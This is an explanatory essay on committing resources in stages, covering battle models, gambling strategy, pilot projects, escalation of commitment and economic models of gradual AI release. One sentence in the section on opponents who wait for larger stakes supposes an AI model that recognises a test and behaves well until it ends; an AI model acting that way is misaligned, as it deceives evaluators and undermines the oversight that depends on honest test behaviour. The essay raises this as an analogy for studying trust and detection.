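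In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, Fain (1977) studied 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most lasting two or three days. She repeated a test that D. Willard had applied to battles fought between 1618 and 1905. The test estimates how a side's losses depend on its own size, using an exponent that should be 0 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. Willard's estimates ranged from −0.27 to −0.87, and Fain's was −0.59. Taken literally, a negative exponent means troops become more deadly as their own side suffers casualties. Neither data set showed that the ratio of forces was a good predictor of who won.

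Part of the explanation may be that commanders choose their battles. An outnumbered general who attacks probably has some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops, so comparing battles that took place will understate the value of numbers. MacKay offers another reason. The square law assumes constant slaughter with everyone engaged, and an army in that situation is unlikely to keep good records, while well-recorded battles tend to be a series of smaller fights. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the law hard to refute.

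An actor deciding whether to split its force would need only a rough estimate of the exponent. If strength is proportional to numbers raised to the power α, two groups of 50 beat 80 when α is below about 1.47 and lose when it is above. α is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. MacKay cites an analysis of a range of battles whose estimates imply an α of about 0.7, at which splitting a force would make it stronger. That is hard to believe as advice, which suggests that such estimates reflect much besides numbers. The actor can learn more by asking whether the opponent could bring its whole force against the first stage. An incumbent with shops in 50 cities can spend heavily to defeat a newcomer that opens in one of them, unless its managers in each city control their own budgets.

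### Bold play when the odds are unfavourable

A different argument for large commitments applies even when small ones have the same chance of success. Suppose a gambler has 25 units and needs 100. She can stake any amount she has on each bet, and wins an equal amount 45% of the time. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that she has the best chance of reaching 100 if she always stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Siegrist's article, also titled "How to Gamble If You Must", compares this strategy, called bold play, with timid play, in which the gambler always makes the minimum bet.

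Under bold play, she has to win twice in a row, first betting 25 and then 50, so her chance of success is 0.45², or about 20%. With bets of one unit, her chance is about 1 in 3.5 million. The table compares four ways of betting at three odds.

| Stake on each bet | Wins 45% of bets | Wins 50% of bets | Wins 55% of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| 25 units | 18% | 25% | 33% |
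| 5 units | 3% | 25% | 64% |
| 1 unit | almost 0% | 25% | 99% |

With a 45% chance of winning each bet, the gambler loses an average of a tenth of every unit she stakes, so she should stake as little as possible in total. Bold play stakes 25 units on the first bet and, if she wins, 50 on the second, an average of 47.5. She therefore loses 4.75 on average and ends with an average of 20.25. Since she ends with either 0 or 100, her chance of reaching 100 is 20.25%. With unit bets she plays about 250 times on average and almost always loses everything. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, she gains an average of a tenth of every unit she stakes, so she should stake more in total. Small bets let her stake far more before she reaches 0 or 100, although she needs about 740 of them on average.

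An actor with unfavourable odds should therefore take few, large risks if it has to reach a fixed target, and an actor with favourable odds should take many small ones. A gambler with no target who wants as much money as possible should not play at 45% at all. Bold play suits someone for whom 90 units are no better than none, such as the owner of a firm that will go bankrupt unless it can repay a loan in full. In the running example, staging and all-in commitment each succeed 60% of the time, but the pilot reduces the gain from 80 to 70, which makes it useless to an actor that needs at least 75 to survive.

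Some features of real decisions complicate the rule. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that bold play may not be best when the casino caps bets at an amount between a quarter and a third of the target. The actor may also not know whether the odds are in its favour, in which case the advice in the table seems contradictory. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that give a gambler who doesn't know the odds close to the best possible chance of reaching the target, whatever the odds are.

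The rule also assumes that the chance of winning doesn't depend on the size of the bet, but under the square law it does. This matters most to the favoured side. Suppose large bets win 55% of the time and unit bets win less often. Unit bets are then better than bold play only if they win more than about 50.1% of the time. An actor with an advantage should therefore check that it keeps that advantage when it commits a little at a time.

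### Concentrating against an opponent who has to spread out

Unlike the gambler, whose odds are fixed, a weaker side facing an opponent can sometimes improve its odds by concentrating its forces. Game theorists study this in Colonel Blotto games, where each side divides a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other side's allocation, and whichever side sends more to a battlefield wins it.

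Suppose an attacker has 40 units, a defender has 60, there are two fields, and the defender wins ties. If the attacker sends 20 units to each field, the defender can hold both with 30 in each. But if the attacker sends all 40 to one field, chosen by coin toss, it wins a field at least half the time, because the defender would need 80 units to put 40 in both. The defender can keep the attacker's chance down to a half by putting 40 units in one field and 20 in the other, also at random. The weaker side gains nothing by spreading out, and concentrating gives it a 50% chance of winning a field until the defender has 80 units.

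Bold play and Blotto both favour concentration by the weaker side, but for different reasons. The gambler wants to face the unfavourable odds as few times as possible, while the attacker wants to be stronger in one place than an opponent who must guard two. The attacker also depends on secrecy, which the gambler doesn't need. An attacker that sends 10 units ahead to test one field could reveal its plan. If the defender sees them and guesses that the rest will follow, it can move 40 units there and reduce the attacker's chance from a half to zero. The attacker could use those 10 units as a decoy and send its main force to the other field, but that force would have only 30 units. A defender that suspected a trick could stop both groups by keeping 30 units in each field.

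## How to size the stages and decide whether to go on

An actor that commits in stages still has to choose the size of each stage and what result would make it stop. In the running example, it commits 20 units and then, after a single good result, the other 80. That works only if the opponent's behaviour at 20 units is a good guide to its behaviour at 100.

### Why relationships start small

American companies looking for suppliers in poorer countries often begin with a small order for a simple product. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, model a firm that has found a possible supplier. The firm can invest in a large project at once, run a pilot, or look for another supplier. The pilot may not reveal whether the large project would succeed, but the firm can raise the chance that it does by spending more on the pilot, for instance by sending engineers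 to the factory.

Suppose the large project costs 100 and returns 200 if it succeeds. A pilot costs 5, has an 80% chance of showing whether the project would succeed, and delays everything by one period, which reduces later payoffs by a tenth. If the firm thinks the project has a 60% chance of success, investing at once is worth 20 on average and starting with a pilot is worth about 47. At 95%, investing at once is better (90 against 77). Below about 7% the firm should look elsewhere, and above about 84% it should skip the pilot. Rauch and Watson find the same general pattern, with starting small suiting partners who are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Starting small is also more common when finding another partner is expensive, because a firm that can easily replace a doubtful supplier has less reason to test it.

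This pilot limits the loss and tests the supplier's ability. Small stakes can also help when a partner is able to cooperate but may be unwilling. Watson suggests that a partner with no interest in long-term cooperation may cheat early, while little is at stake. He gives the example of arms treaties, which countries usually agree in phases because a huge, quick agreement would be disastrous for a country that kept its word if the other cheated. In his *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who are unsure of each other choose the stakes together, then decide separately whether to cooperate. In the best equilibria they generally start small, and good and bad partners soon behave differently. Two good partners can then cooperate, however pessimistic they were at the start.

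### Opponents who wait for larger stakes

A bad partner will cheat early only if it expects no better opportunity later. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. That person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate information or useful services, and may eventually gain by exploiting that reputation. A supplier that plans to disappear with a large deposit can first deliver six small orders on time. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves well until the test ends would pose the same problem.

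In the running example, suppose a share f of the opponents that would resist hide this during the pilot. The overall chance of resistance is still 0.4, but against these opponents the actor goes on and loses 58 more units than if it had stopped. The staged plan then averages

37.2 − 0.4 × 58 × f = 37.2 − 23.2f.

The staged plan loses its advantage over all-in commitment when f reaches about 57%. If every resister passes the pilot, the actor learns nothing from it, and the staged plan is worth 14, compared with 24 for going all in.

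The actor has to deal with the possibility of pretence when it designs the pilot, because it can't repair the problem at the gate. When 57% of resisters pass, an opponent that has given way to the pilot still has a 28% chance of resisting later. Stopping is better than going on only if that chance is above about 59%, so the actor should continue, even though it would have done just as well without the pilot.

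The number of opponents who pretend should depend partly on how hard the actor tries to detect them. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models people who pass themselves off as members of another group. In the model, the amount of pretence depends on efforts to detect it, and those efforts depend on how common it is. If detection is moderately accurate, pretence may be rare even when the stakes are very high.

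The same reasoning applies at the gate. Suppose a check uses 5 units and always exposes a resister, which saves the actor 58. The check is worthwhile if more than about 9% of the opponents that passed the pilot are resisters. The actor would always check if pretence were more common than that, making it pointless to pretend, and would never check if it were rarer. Pretence therefore settles where the actor is indifferent between checking and not checking. At that point about 14% of resisters pretend, and the staged plan averages about 34. A check that used fewer units would lower that share. If opponents had more to gain from pretending, the share would stay the same, but the actor would have to check more often.

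### How fast the stakes can grow

Growing stakes give a hostile opponent a reason to wait. Suppose it can turn on the actor only once, because the actor will then withdraw, and that its gain is proportional to the amount at stake. Let δ be its discount factor from one stage to the next. If the stake is x now and y at the next stage, the opponent prefers to wait when

δy > x, or y/x > 1/δ.

The actor can remove this reason to wait by raising the stakes by a factor of at most 1/δ per stage. Under that limit, waiting two or more stages doesn't help the opponent either, because the opponent discounts the gain again at each stage.

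At δ = 0.8 the largest safe factor is 1.25. The stakes can rise from 20 units to 100 in eight increases: 25, 31, 39, 49, 61, 76, 95 and 100.

| Opponent's discount factor | Largest safe growth per stage | Increases needed from 20 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 16 |

The jump in the running example is safe only against an opponent so impatient that a gain at the next stage is worth a fifth as much to it as the same gain today. Baghirov (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, finds a related condition in a model where someone hires an agent of unknown loyalty for up to three periods. The best stakes leave a disloyal agent indifferent in each period between behaving well and revealing its disloyalty.

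Slow growth can greatly reduce the payoff from success. In the running example, adding one stage reduces that payoff by 10 units, and if each of eight increases did the same, it would fall to zero. A plan that exposes every resister at the first stage is better than going all in only if the actor loses less than 4 units on each of the eight increases. If each increase loses 10 units, the plan is better only with three increases or fewer, and three increases remove the reason to wait only for opponents with a discount factor below about 0.58.

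Shorter stages don't speed up the total increase. The opponent has less time to wait for each step, so each step has to be smaller. If the opponent discounts the future by 3% a month, a fivefold increase has to take about 53 months, whether the actor makes it in eight steps or fifty.

The actor can do better by making waiting less attractive. Suppose an inspection between stages has a 25% chance of exposing a disguised opponent. That lowers the opponent's effective discount factor from 0.8 to 0.6, and four increases are enough. Rauch and Watson likewise find that firms that monitor their partners more have less need to start small.

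An early stage can also require something that harms a hostile opponent. If the opponent loses half as much by behaving well as it would gain by betrayal at the same stake, the largest safe factor rises from 1.25 to 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9, and three increases are enough. *Starting Small to Communicate* (Atakan, Kockesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds a similar pattern in a model of two parties who exchange advice: the greater the potential conflict of interest, the smaller the initial stakes and the faster they grow. An opponent that gains from behaving well is more worrying. If it gains a fifth as much from each honest stage as it would from betrayal, the safe factor falls to 1, so it will delay betrayal if the stakes grow at all.

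The rule requires a good estimate of δ, which the actor may not have. A firm about to run out of cash is impatient, while an intelligence service may be willing to wait for years. The rule also assumes that a small betrayal is worth something to the opponent. An opponent that wants to bankrupt the actor gains nothing from a loss of 20 units that the actor can survive, so no schedule of small increases will lead it to betray early.

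The actor must also keep to its schedule. If a hostile opponent would have attacked at 20 units, the actor has good reason to trust one that cooperates and to commit the other 80 immediately. But a hostile opponent that expects this will cooperate at 20 units and wait to attack until the other 80 are committed. Slow increases therefore work only if the actor would continue them even after they seem pointless. Watson's results depend on a similar point, because good and bad partners separate quickly in *Starting Small and Commitment* but not in his 1999 model, which lets partners renegotiate their plans.

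### Experiments on gradual commitment

In July 2010, an experiment at Renmin University of China in Beijing tested whether raising the stakes gradually helps a group work together. The 256 participants, mostly students, played in groups of four for 12 periods. In each period, every player received 20 points and could contribute either a fixed amount, the stake, or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stake. Economists call this a weakest-link game because a single player can make the whole group fail. The players couldn't communicate, knew only the current stake, and learned after each period only whether all four had contributed.

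The researchers compared three paths, with 18 groups on each. All groups faced the same high stake from period 7 onwards, which was 14 points in most sessions and 12 in two.

| Path | Stakes in periods 1–6 | Groups succeeding in period 7 | Groups succeeding in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | High stake throughout | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Low, then a jump | 2 throughout | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
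| Gradual | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

Starting with a low stake helped because a group succeeded only if every member contributed. In the first period, over 90% of players contributed when the stake was 2, and about 60% when it was high. If four players decide independently, those rates imply that about 66% of groups would succeed at the low stake and 13% at the high one, which is close to the actual results. Groups that failed rarely recovered, and groups that succeeded usually kept succeeding when the stake stayed the same or rose slightly.

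The jump undid much of this advantage. About 70% of the groups on that path were succeeding at a stake of 2, but only a third succeeded once the stake rose to the high level. The share of players contributing fell by only about 15 percentage points, but many of those who stopped were in groups that had been succeeding. The evidence that gradual increases work better than a jump is weaker than the evidence that they work better than starting high. The difference between gradual increases and the jump was not quite statistically significant over periods 7 to 12 as a whole (p = 0.06).

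The researchers then shuffled the players into new groups at the high stake. Players from the gradual path were more likely to contribute at first (86% versus 74%), but the difference disappeared by the second period. They had learned to trust the people they had played with, and some of that trust carried over to strangers.

A player in this game gains nothing when the others fail. A player who expects the others to contribute does best by contributing too, so success at a low stake is reliable evidence of what the group will do next. But a hostile opponent gains by building up trust and then exploiting it, so the steady growth in trust that helped the groups in Beijing would also help such an opponent.

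The prisoner's dilemma is closer to that situation, because each player can gain at the other's expense. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin play it for 20 rounds, with two games per round and a new partner each round. In each game, a player could take x points or give the other player 3x. The values of x in the two games added up to 10, and the computer varied how much of that total went to the second game.

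| Share of stakes in second game | Cooperation in first game | Cooperation in second game | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Joint payoffs could range from 20 to 60. They were highest when the second game was about one and a half to two times as important as the first, so starting small helped. But the smaller the first game, the less informative its result was. Both players cooperated in the first game in 232 of the pairings where both games had something at stake. Both cooperated again in only 26 of these (11%), and both defected in 127.

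In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) let players choose the split themselves. Joint payoffs again peaked with 60% of the stakes in the second game, and players moved towards that split as they gained experience. Those who chose it also earned more than players who had it imposed on them, perhaps because proposing a sensible split is a sign of good intentions. Andreoni and colleagues warn against making the first stage too small, because anyone can cooperate when the stakes are trivial, which makes it "cheap talk".

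That advice conflicts with the aim of risking little in the pilot. Under the growth rule, the actor learns from a betrayal at 20 units that the opponent can't be trusted, but learns almost nothing from cooperation at 20 units if the next stage is 100 units.

Baghirov's online experiment comes closest to modelling a hostile opponent, because the agent's preferences probably conflicted with the employer's. Employers earned more when the stakes started small and grew than when they were equal in every period. Much of the benefit in this model comes from the agent behaving well while it protects its reputation. An actor that profits from each stage, like a company whose supplier delivers the early orders, may therefore do well even if the cooperation is feigned, provided it limits how much it commits to the last stage. The actor in the running example gains only information from its pilot, so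 feigned cooperation doesn't help it.

### Writing the gate

Planners should set the terms of a gate before the stage begins: what the stage has to show, who will decide, what result stops the project, and what happens if the evidence is unclear. A stage might, for example, consist of opening in one city to find out whether the incumbent will start a price war.

| Part of the gate | Too vague to use | Specific enough to use |
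|---|---|---|
| What the stage must show | A manageable competitive response | The incumbent's prices in the city stay within 5% of their earlier level for six months |
| Who decides | The expansion team | A finance committee whose members did not propose the expansion |
| What stops the project | Serious problems | A price cut of more than 5% that lasts two months, or losses above the pilot's budget |
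| What happens if the evidence is unclear | Keep monitoring | One extension of three months, then stop |

The test should be hard for a resister to pass. An incumbent can easily hold its prices steady in one city for six months while it prepares to fight elsewhere. The firm will learn more if it also checks whether the incumbent is building up cash, or offers a supply agreement that the incumbent would lose money by breaking. In an arms treaty, destroying missiles is better evidence of good faith than moving them out of range, because a country that plans to cheat would want the missiles back.

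The gate should also fix the size of the next stage. Otherwise a good result at 20 units becomes an argument for committing everything, and a patient opponent can count on that.

Unclear results need the most thought, because they are common and people can interpret them as they like. In Rauch and Watson's model, a firm whose pilot is inconclusive is back where it started, so it runs the pilot again. Suppose the pilot in the running example is inconclusive, and the delay from a second one would reduce the actor's payoff by another 10 units. Going on without a second pilot yields 14 on average. Repeating the pilot yields an average of 31.2 if the second one gives a clear result, and 4 if it doesn't and the actor then goes on anyway. Repeating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a clear result is at least about 37%.

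In Rauch and Watson's model, the firm knows the chance that a pilot will give an answer, but a real actor has to estimate it and should lower the estimate after each pilot that gives none. Limiting repeats to one or two keeps the actor from repeatedly running a pilot that can't answer the question.

If the pilot's result is unclear and the actor can't repeat it, the right default depends on why it was unclear. With a 40% chance of resistance, going on averages 14 and stopping loses 12, so the actor should go on if the result is uninformative. But a hostile opponent may have made the result unclear. If resisters are more than about twice as likely as other opponents to produce an unclear result, the chance of resistance rises above 59% and the actor should stop.

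### How staged projects escape being stopped

A clear result helps only if the actor acts on it. An actor that sees resistance and continues anyway loses as much as one that a resister has deceived, so the threshold is the same. If the actor would fail to stop in more than 57% of the cases where it should, going all in at the start would be better. The two problems also add up. If 30% of resisters hide and the actor fails to stop for 40% of the others, it will continue against 58% of resisters, which is enough to remove the advantage of staging.

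In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal (2004) explain why stopping can be hard even for sensible managers. The holder of a financial option can decide by comparing the market price with the price in the contract, but a firm that has developed a new technology can always change what it is trying to do. It can look for other customers if the first ones don't want the product, or try a different design if the first one fails. The firm can show that the project hasn't succeeded so far, but it can hardly prove that no version would. A pilot meant to test one plan then becomes a search for any plan that might justify the money.

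The search is sometimes worthwhile, since firms find profitable uses they hadn't planned for. According to Adner and Levinthal, a firm that fixes its goals in advance can stop on time but will miss some of these discoveries, while one that leaves its goals open gives up much of the benefit of being able to stop. A reasonable compromise is to treat a new goal as a new project, which needs its own pilot and budget and has to compete with other uses of the actor's resources.

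Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive who divided research money between two parts of a company. Students who had picked a part that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while the other groups gave $8 million to $10 million. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should spend the last of its research budget on a plane when a rival was already selling a better one. About 85% said yes if the project was 90% complete, but only 17% did if it hadn't begun.

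These decisions were hypothetical, and the participants had nothing of their own at risk. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, 1997) examined real loans at 132 Californian banks over nine years. Banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after a change of senior managers. The new managers may have wanted to blame their predecessors and start with clean books, but even so, the people who had made the loans were slower to admit the losses.

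Both remedies in the sample gate have some experimental support. William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, found that managers were less committed to a failing product when they had to follow a decision rule fixed in advance, or when someone new made the decision.

Escalation usually shows in how people talk about a project before it shows in the accounts. A team may propose a new measure of success after a bad result on the old one, or ask to postpone the gate until conditions are fairer. It may justify the next stage by what it has already spent, or report how much work it has done when the gate was meant to assess how the opponent responded. Any of these can be innocent, as when the original measure was a poor one. To tell the cases apart, a decision-maker can ask the team, before the next results arrive, to name a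 result that would make it recommend stopping, because the next stage isn't a test if the team can't name one.

An actor can also spend on the next stage before deciding whether to go on. A firm that signs leases in ten more cities while its pilot is still running makes stopping more expensive before it knows whether it should stop. In the running example, if early orders and contracts for the main stage had already raised the loss from stopping above 70 units, going on would be the right decision even after meeting resistance. The actor would then have made an all-in commitment without deciding to, because the early spending had already settled the choice.

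## Models of how fast to release an AI capability

A company that has built a new AI capability can release it to everyone at once or to a growing number of users, with a gate before each increase. How long it should spend at each stage depends on where information about harm comes from. A slow release lets people learn about harm while little is at stake if they learn as time passes, even without use, but it slows the learning if they learn only from use. Economists have modelled both cases since 2023, and more recent models add safety research, attackers and rival developers.

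### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses. In such a disaster, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so each year without one lowers the probability that one is coming.

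If µ is the chance that a disaster is still to come, the odds µ/(1 − µ) shrink by the factor e^(−λt) over t years. With a 20% chance at the start and λ = 0.05 a year, µ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds

µ × λ × η × (loss from being unable to switch back),

where η is the chance that it can't. Sectors with little potential for damage meet this condition first, so the best path is gradual. This is the irreversibility effect again, spread over many sectors.

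Adoption is also usually convex, meaning that it speeds up. When µ halves, it becomes worth switching a sector that could do roughly twice as much damage. Since µ eventually falls by about the same percentage every year, the tolerable level of damage eventually grows about exponentially.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the discount rate is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year, η is 50%, and potential damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The table shows the share of sectors that should have switched, calculated with their formula.

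| Years since the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

After the first couple of decades, the faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's power, and it continues forever in a sector that can't switch back. The present value of that damage is about 71 times the first year's damage at 2.6% growth, and 500 times at 3.8%. Switching a year earlier still gains only one year of extra output, so faster growth increases the harm from a mistake much more than the harm from a short delay.

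This result depends on the new technology improving at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. An AI company that pays for its next model with revenue from the current one would lose progress by waiting. The result also requires damage to exceed the benefits in every sector after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman show that without this condition, faster growth can speed up adoption.

The timescale is even less certain. With λ at 0.05, a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. If the average were two years, the formula would give full adoption after about 12 years instead of 43, at 2.6% growth. The example is therefore better evidence for the shape of the adoption path than for a forty-year rollout of AI.

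### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" because evidence of harm can appear without anyone using the technology. In his own model, a planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that share.

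Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. The planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. The table shows the best first-period share when the planner can learn from use.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Use teaches, adoption reversible | Use teaches, adoption irreversible |
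|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a 35% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. The planner then has a 65% chance of gaining 1 in the second period and can otherwise withdraw. That prospect is worth 0.585 today, more than the expected loss, so the experiment is worthwhile. If the planner can't withdraw, a smaller first step limits the damage. The chance to learn leads an optimistic planner to adopt less and a mildly pessimistic one to adopt some AI instead of none.

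Gans's advice to release quickly is strongest for harms that appear only once the public uses a technology. A laboratory can test whether a model gives dangerous technical instructions, but it can't easily test how students will change their habits once they all have the model, or how people will respond to a new social media algorithm.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that use teaches, but in their model a small trial can teach a lot. A developer first releases its algorithm to m users, and the chance of learning about its harms is

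(m/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that makes learning certain and α is less than 1. If α is a half and κ is the whole population, a trial with 1% of the population has a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 25% has a 50% chance.

In the running example, the assumption about detection determines whether staging beats going all in. Suppose the 20-unit pilot reveals a resister only some of the time, and the actor continues unless it does. Under Gans's assumption, the chance of detection is 20%, so the staged plan averages 18.6, less than the 24 from going all in. Under Guerreiro and colleagues' formula with α = 0.5, the chance is about 45% and the staged plan averages 24.4. A developer choosing the size of a trial therefore needs to know how quickly additional users stop revealing new problems.

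When full release would do more harm than good on average, the best trial size balances the later value of information against the expected loss from each test user. Λ is the ratio of that value to that loss, measured per person. If α is 1/2 and κ is the whole population, the best trial covers (Λ/2)² of the population, which is about 6% when Λ is 0.5 and 25% when Λ is 1. A developer that ignores harm to others has a higher Λ than a regulator, so it tests on too many people. It may also release the product after a trial result that should have stopped the release.

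Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax on realised harm doesn't solve this if the developer is too optimistic, because it expects to pay little. They propose that a regulator decide whether a trial is necessary and then, after seeing the results, whether to allow a wider release. In their model, this achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. However, they assume that the developer can fully reverse the trial.

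### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. It uses a grid with time on one axis and the technology's level, meaning how far a firm has developed or deployed it, on the other. A firm learns both by raising the level and by waiting. A firm that reaches a high level in a year will know different things from one that stays at a low level for five years. Even if the two firms shared everything they learned, they might miss a side effect that appears only after long use on a large scale.

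A regulator in this setting may know less than the firm, and it doesn't know how the firm learns. The firm may also gain more than society does from success or suffer less from harm. An adaptive speed limit caps the level of release at each date based on what the regulator has learned by then, though the firm can always go more slowly. For example, a regulator might let a firm serve 10% of its potential users in the first year and 40% in the second, but keep the cap at 10% if serious incidents occur.

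The best cap is the pace the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and used only its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows. The firm might know nothing more than the regulator, in which case no rule can do better than direct control. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the cap. Because it is at least as keen on the technology as society is, its caution then reflects information or option value that society would also want it to act on.

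The guarantee may fail if a firm is more cautious than society, for instance because it fears lawsuits. It also only makes the worst case as good as possible, and that worst case could still be bad if the regulator learns slowly.

The second theorem shows that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where it could replace the rest of the policy with one that is at least as good in every case and better in some. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to change its mind may adjust its behaviour to influence the new rule. The slow schedule of stakes in the previous section worked only if the actor was bound to continue it, whereas the regulator has no reason to abandon its speed limit.

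This model assumes that the technology's level can never fall. That fits downloadable model weights, which a developer can't recall once people have copied them, but not a model that a company runs on its own servers and can still restrict or withdraw. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier model in which learning comes only from use, also favours caps that adapt to new information.

### Using the extra time

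Time may also help because researchers use it to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Each month of running a powerful AI system adds some danger, and so does each step to a stronger one. Going slowly adds months of exposure without reducing the danger of the steps.

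Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe during 18 months of full-speed development at 75%. In his scenario, half of the danger comes from running models and half from the steps. If the company took twice as long and learned nothing more about safety, the chance would therefore rise to 87.5%.

In Gan's model, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk and also limit the delay to 12 months, so that a rival doesn't catch up. The final AI model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the cap, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to it. The research therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and the company has 30. The company cannot meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

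If the original development path carries a 69% chance of catastrophe, the company can cut that to 8% by learning first and then developing at full speed. It spends a year on safety research alone, while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the original path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This policy loses 13% of the value of services to customers over five years.

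These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on computing power continuing to double every six months during the pause. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this sense. Even so, in the model, the safety gained from a delay can vary greatly depending on how the company uses it.

Bostrom (2026) often favours a different order, in which developers move quickly to advanced capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. His calculation counts only people alive today, who would lose years of life if they waited long for AI's medical benefits. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, the best delay is short when safety improves very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. A late pause makes sense if researchers need the advanced system to make it safe, but it can't prevent harm that occurs before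 the pause.

### Giving defenders a head start

Unlike the models above, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) includes an opponent who uses the capability. It studies an AI model that can find software flaws, which helps both the defenders who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. The developer chooses between public release, early access for defenders, and an embargo that leaves both sides with the previous model. The two sides then race over 48 weekly rounds.

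The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or to work backwards from a published patch. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its stronger successor, Claude Mythos Preview, these probabilities imply the following average times for one flaw, excluding attacks that work backwards from a patch.

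| Release policy | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Public release | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Early access, if the window is long enough | 11.7 | 10.2 |

The better AI model speeds up both sides, but public release widens the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3. Early access puts the defender about 1.5 weeks ahead. The gap between the two sides' capabilities is therefore what matters in this analysis, and neither public release nor an embargo creates one.

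Landolt and colleagues find that the best early-access window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. With two flaws, early access reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. The researchers repeated the calculation for four successive pairs of AI models, drawing the success probabilities at random 150 times for each pair. Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws.

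### How far to trust the head start

The success probabilities come from a panel of five language models, all versions of GPT-5.1 given different expert roles and the same evidence. Their disagreement probably understates the real uncertainty, since they could all make the same mistake. The 80% to 95% figure is how often the result holds despite the panel's disagreement, not the chance that early access is the right policy.

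Landolt and colleagues also chose the developer's loss from delay, setting it at 0.05 per week on a scale where a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw does damage of 1. They wanted a value that didn't make the decision trivial. If the loss were much lower, the developer could simply wait as long as possible, and if it were much higher, the developer could release at once. Early access remained best for Mythos Preview across the range they examined, but the best length varied. With two flaws, a 24-week window gains 3.48 in welfare, so it is better than public release only if the loss from delay is below about 0.145 per week.

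The assumption that defenders alone get early access is more serious. Attackers in the model stay with the older AI model until the window closes, but real ones might steal the new one or obtain something similar elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that defenders have protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at rate d, attackers find a substitute at rate s, and the window lasts T years, the chance is

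d/(d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)T)).

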